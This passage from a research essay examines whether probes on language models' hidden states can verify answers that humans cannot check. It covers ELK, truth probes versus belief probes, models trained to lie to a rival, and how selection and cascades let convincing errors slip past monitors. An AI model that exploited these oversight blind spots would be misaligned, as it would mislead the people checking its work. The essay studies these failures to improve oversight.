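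The claim that a probe can learn from checkable answers has more support, since latent verifiers clearly predict the correctness label on new problems of the kind they were trained on. But instead of correctness, the probe may have learned difficulty, style or, in scalable oversight, what a human checker would believe.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain this possibility with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the cameras will show after each plan, and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans might look good because they replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the AI must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, even though the video doesn't show it. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is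 the problem of getting a model to report such facts.

A reporter answers questions using the predictor's internal computation. The obvious approach is to train it on simple cases where people are sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues point out that this training could produce either a direct translator, which converts what the predictor represents about the diamond into an answer, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the plan and the video. Both give the same answers in the simple cases, so they have the same training loss. If labelers make any mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them.

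"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" says that direct translation might well be the most natural way to answer, since the predictor has already inferred what is going on. It does not claim that training would produce the human simulator. But its goal is a method that works even in the worst case, and nothing in the training data rules the simulator out.

The same ambiguity affects a latent verifier. Suppose a developer trains one on legal reports about small companies, each with 20 pages of records that a human checker reads in full. Training could produce a truth probe, which scores right answers 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1, or a belief probe, whose score depends on how convincing the checker would find the answer. If the checker is never fooled, both probes give the same scores and have an average loss of 0.105. If the checker instead mislabeled one report in a hundred, the truth probe's loss would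 rise to 0.127 and the belief probe's would stay the same.

The developer then applies the verifier to answers about a company with thousands of pages of records, too many for the checker to read. The generator's answers to one question fall into four groups.

| Answer | Share | Truth probe | Belief probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with evidence the checker would follow | 20% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Right, but based on a document the checker would overlook | 10% | 0.9 | 0.3 |
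| Wrong, with a visible mistake | 68% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wrong, but convincing because it omits the document that refutes it | 2% | 0.1 | 0.95 |

With the truth probe, best-of-n is right unless all n answers are wrong, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. The belief probe selects a convincing error whenever the candidates include one, so accuracy is 0.98ⁿ − 0.68ⁿ. The checker would approve the belief probe's choice with probability 1 − 0.78ⁿ, the chance that the candidates include an answer from the first or last group.

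| n | Truth probe, accuracy | Belief probe, accuracy | Belief probe, checker approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 22% |
| 4 | 76% | 71% | 63% |
| 16 | almost 100% | 72% | 98% |
| 64 | almost 100% | 27% | almost 100% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 1% | almost 100% |

The belief probe's accuracy collapses, as any verifier's does when false positives are at the top of its ranking. This case is worse because the person checking the answers sees steady improvement. A spot check by that person would support raising n from 16 to 256, even though this makes nearly every selected answer wrong.

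Accuracy collapses only if the convincing errors score higher than the clear right answers. If the two tied, accuracy would level off at about 91%. An error could be more convincing because an answer that ignores an awkward document can be simpler than one that deals with it. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) also cites evidence that training on human feedback can make models more convincing without making them more accurate.

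### Probes tested beyond their training labels

A toy experiment shows that this ambiguity can arise. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, told language models a secret bit and rewarded them for reporting it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. He then trained a probe to detect the true bit, using only conversations with the ally. In those conversations, the true bit is always the answer the task calls for, so the labels can't show which of the two the probe has learned.

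For a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that always lied to the rival, a probe trained only on conversations with the ally had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival, ranking the true bits almost perfectly in reverse. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so they still contained the information. The second probe also had about twice as much training data, but more conversations with the ally alone could not have resolved the ambiguity.

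Validation on the easy cases did not show whether a probe would work on the hard ones. For a Llama model instructed to deceive a rival, Jayabahu compared two probes that both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly. On the same rival conversations, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

The game is much simpler than real oversight, since the prompt states the bit and the answer is a single character. Still, it suggests a remedy, which is to train the probe on some cases where the truth and the checker's belief differ. A developer could create these cases by withholding documents from the checkers and using the full records to label the answers. This would help only if what the probe learned also held for errors nobody had thought to construct.

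Some experiments with more varied questions are encouraging. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially those on the middle layers, usually detected the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports reasonable generalisation from limited supervision, and Li and Zhu's HSRM was still useful on olympiad problems after training on grade-school ones.

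Other results suggest that probes transfer only narrowly. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes transferred well among simple factual tasks but poorly to harder ones, such as counting. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, likewise concluded that what probes learn about truthfulness is specific to particular skills.

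Campos and colleagues tested transfer in a setting close to oversight. They had two models judge whether their own programs were correct, then trained probes to predict when those verdicts could be trusted. On competition-style puzzles, the probes had AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.83 for the two models. On practical programming tasks, the same probes scored 0.48 for both models, slightly worse than chance. Probes for whether the program itself was correct transferred better, but largely because they detected how difficult the task was.

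They also tried restricting the probe to a small part of the hidden state that controls the verdict. They found this part by copying values from one input to another and checking that the verdict changed accordingly. When the programming language changed, this probe kept an AUROC of 0.73 for one model, compared with 0.67 for an ordinary probe. However, the advantage came mainly from identifying problems on which the model judged badly. Within a problem, both probes scored about 0.62. The method had no clear advantage with the other model.

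Canavan and colleagues designed their tests around features that a probe might detect instead of truth. They trained one probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger and compared it with several methods that use no labels. In one test, each grade-school problem had a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points.

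Another test involved judging whether political statements were true. Nearly every method, including the probe trained on number comparisons, gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. The same kind of probe did much better at separating malicious from safe computer commands, with an AUROC of 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model, though only 0.67 on an 8-billion-parameter one. Canavan and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable. They also warn that where no true labels exist, a method's failure could go unnoticed until it does serious harm.

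Research on fine-tuning with flawed labels is somewhat more hopeful. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment in which a GPT-4-level model learned a task from the predictions of a GPT-2-level model and clearly outperformed it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used no outside labels and matched training on correct labels on two standard benchmarks, including GSM8K. Canavan and colleagues argue that such benchmarks are too easy a test because they contain no feature more prominent than the truth. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), models trained on flawed labels still fall short of those trained on true ones, and confidently wrong labels do the most harm when the task changes. Convincing errors are likely to produce such labels.

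The evidence therefore doesn't support relying on a latent verifier's score as the final judgment of work that nobody can check. The score may still be useful for deciding which work to check more carefully.

### Cascades

A cascade applies a classifier that uses little compute to every input and passes the uncertain cases to one that uses more. Google uses probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested a cascade for this with two thresholds. The system treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, and as an attack if it is above the upper one. A language model judges only the requests in between.

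On its own, the chosen probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The weighting counts false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks. A cascade of the two had a lower error than Flash alone and cost about one fiftieth as much. The error bars are wide, so the saving is more certain than the improvement in accuracy.

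These probes judge requests rather than the correctness of answers, and experts could label the examples. Even so, the probes did not always transfer to new kinds of prompts. A simple linear probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, while the chosen probe, which looks for the most suspicious short stretch of text, missed 3%. When another model disguised the attacks as part of a story, the chosen probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%.

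A cascade can correct the probe's mistake on an answer only if the answer's score falls between the two thresholds. In the legal example, suppose the system accepts answers that the belief probe scores above 0.8, rejects those below 0.2, and sends the rest to an expert who is always right. The expert sees the right answers based on an overlooked document, because they score 0.3. But the system accepts the convincing errors, which score 0.95, without sending them to the expert.

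Selection makes this worse, because the highest score among many candidates is rarely uncertain. As n rises from 4 to 64, the share of selected answers that the expert reviews falls from 16% to almost zero, and the rate at which the system accepts a convincing error rises from 8% to 73%. Low uncertainty is therefore poor evidence of safety when the system has selected for high scores.

Uncertainty can also be low where it should be high. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements, which have no agreed right answer. The methods they tested were about as confident on the value judgements as on the mathematics, so a cascade might accept or reject many value judgements without review.

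Reviewing a random sample of answers avoids this dependence on the score. If the expert in the legal example reviewed 50 of the answers selected at n = 64, about 36 would be wrong, which would expose the problem at once. Random review reveals the error rate but doesn't correct the answers nobody reviews.

Another option is to send an answer for review when a different model disagrees with it. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on MMLU, a model of the same size from another family was as good a checker as a much stronger model, but that a stronger checker did help on open-ended trivia questions. Disagreement can catch errors that the generator's own probe scores highly, but not misconceptions that both models share, which may be common. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues found that probes on a model's own hidden states generally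 predicted its correctness no better than probes on another model's. They suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right.

### Spending checks where they matter

In *Best-of-Evidence*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) consider whether a check could change which candidate the system selects, rather than how uncertain an answer is. Their method breaks the candidates into individual claims and records which candidates assert or deny each one, so a single check can raise some candidates' scores and lower others.

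Suppose three descriptions of a chest scan have scores of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.10. All three say that the image is an X-ray, so checking that claim can't help to choose between them. The first says there is fluid in the left lung and the second denies it. If a check of this claim multiplies the odds of the candidates it supports by four, and divides the odds of those it contradicts by four, there are two possible results:

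- If the check finds fluid, the first candidate rises to 0.86 and the second falls to 0.20.
- If it finds none, the first falls to 0.27 and the second rises to 0.80.

If both results are equally likely, the expected top score is 0.83, a gain of 0.23 over the current 0.60. The method divides each check's expected gain by the resources it needs, runs the check with the highest ratio, updates the scores, and repeats until the resources run out or no check seems worthwhile.

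Checking claims shared across candidates can greatly reduce the number of checks needed. If 16 candidates cover every combination of yes and no on four claims, four exact checks identify the right candidate, while checking whole candidates one at a time could take 15. Real candidates rarely differ this neatly. Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the improvement, which depends on how much the checks add to the information already available to the system.

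The experiments used four sets of questions about medical images. A 30-billion-parameter model generated 16 candidates per question, and a much larger model carried out the checks. The method correctly answered some questions that the majority vote got wrong, but it didn't help everywhere. Some checks were unreliable, and only 62% to 82% of the questions, depending on the set, had at least one correct candidate.

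Zhang and colleagues start from how often each answer appears. A latent verifier's scores could replace these frequencies, but the method would inherit some of the verifier's overconfidence. If a false positive scores 0.97 and the next candidate 0.60, one contradicting check of the same strength only changes the scores to 0.89 and 0.86. The false positive still ranks first, so the method assigns no value to that check, even though two such checks would reverse the order.

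### When the output can be checked directly

Probing a model's internals adds little when its output reveals enough to judge an answer. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured how much hidden states add. They built a strong detector from the prompt, the answer's text, the token probabilities and the agreement among repeated samples, then added hidden states and recorded the change in AUROC.

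In one task, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had to recall the catalogue number of a known software weakness or attack technique. An answer counted as an error if it contained a number that doesn't exist. Hidden states detected these errors well on their own, but adding them to the other signals raised the AUROC by only 0.002 to 0.004. For Qwen, the number alone gave an AUROC of 0.98, and looking it up in the catalogue would show for certain whether it exists.

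On multiple-choice security questions, the gain from hidden states was 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the detector also used the full text of the model's response. Hidden states therefore make some errors easier to detect, but the improvement is much smaller than a probe's standalone score would suggest. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, a simple rule based only on length located errors better than both probes in all 20 comparisons.

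A probe can still be useful if it gains only a little over every other signal, because some of those signals take a lot of computation. Li and colleagues' detector needs several samples for each question, while a probe needs only the hidden states from one. A probe can also score an answer before it is finished.

The case for a latent verifier is weakest where an exact check is easy, as with catalogue numbers or Countdown sums. It is also weak where no check exists, because nobody could tell a truth probe from a belief probe. The best opportunities are tasks where a trustworthy check exists but is too expensive to run on every answer. A developer can run the check on a sample, train the probe on the results, and keep checking some of the answers the probe selects. Goodfire's hallucination probes began this way, with labels from a model that could search the web. In the legal example, lawyers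 could read the complete records of a few large companies, including some cases where the probe is confident that the generator's answer is right.
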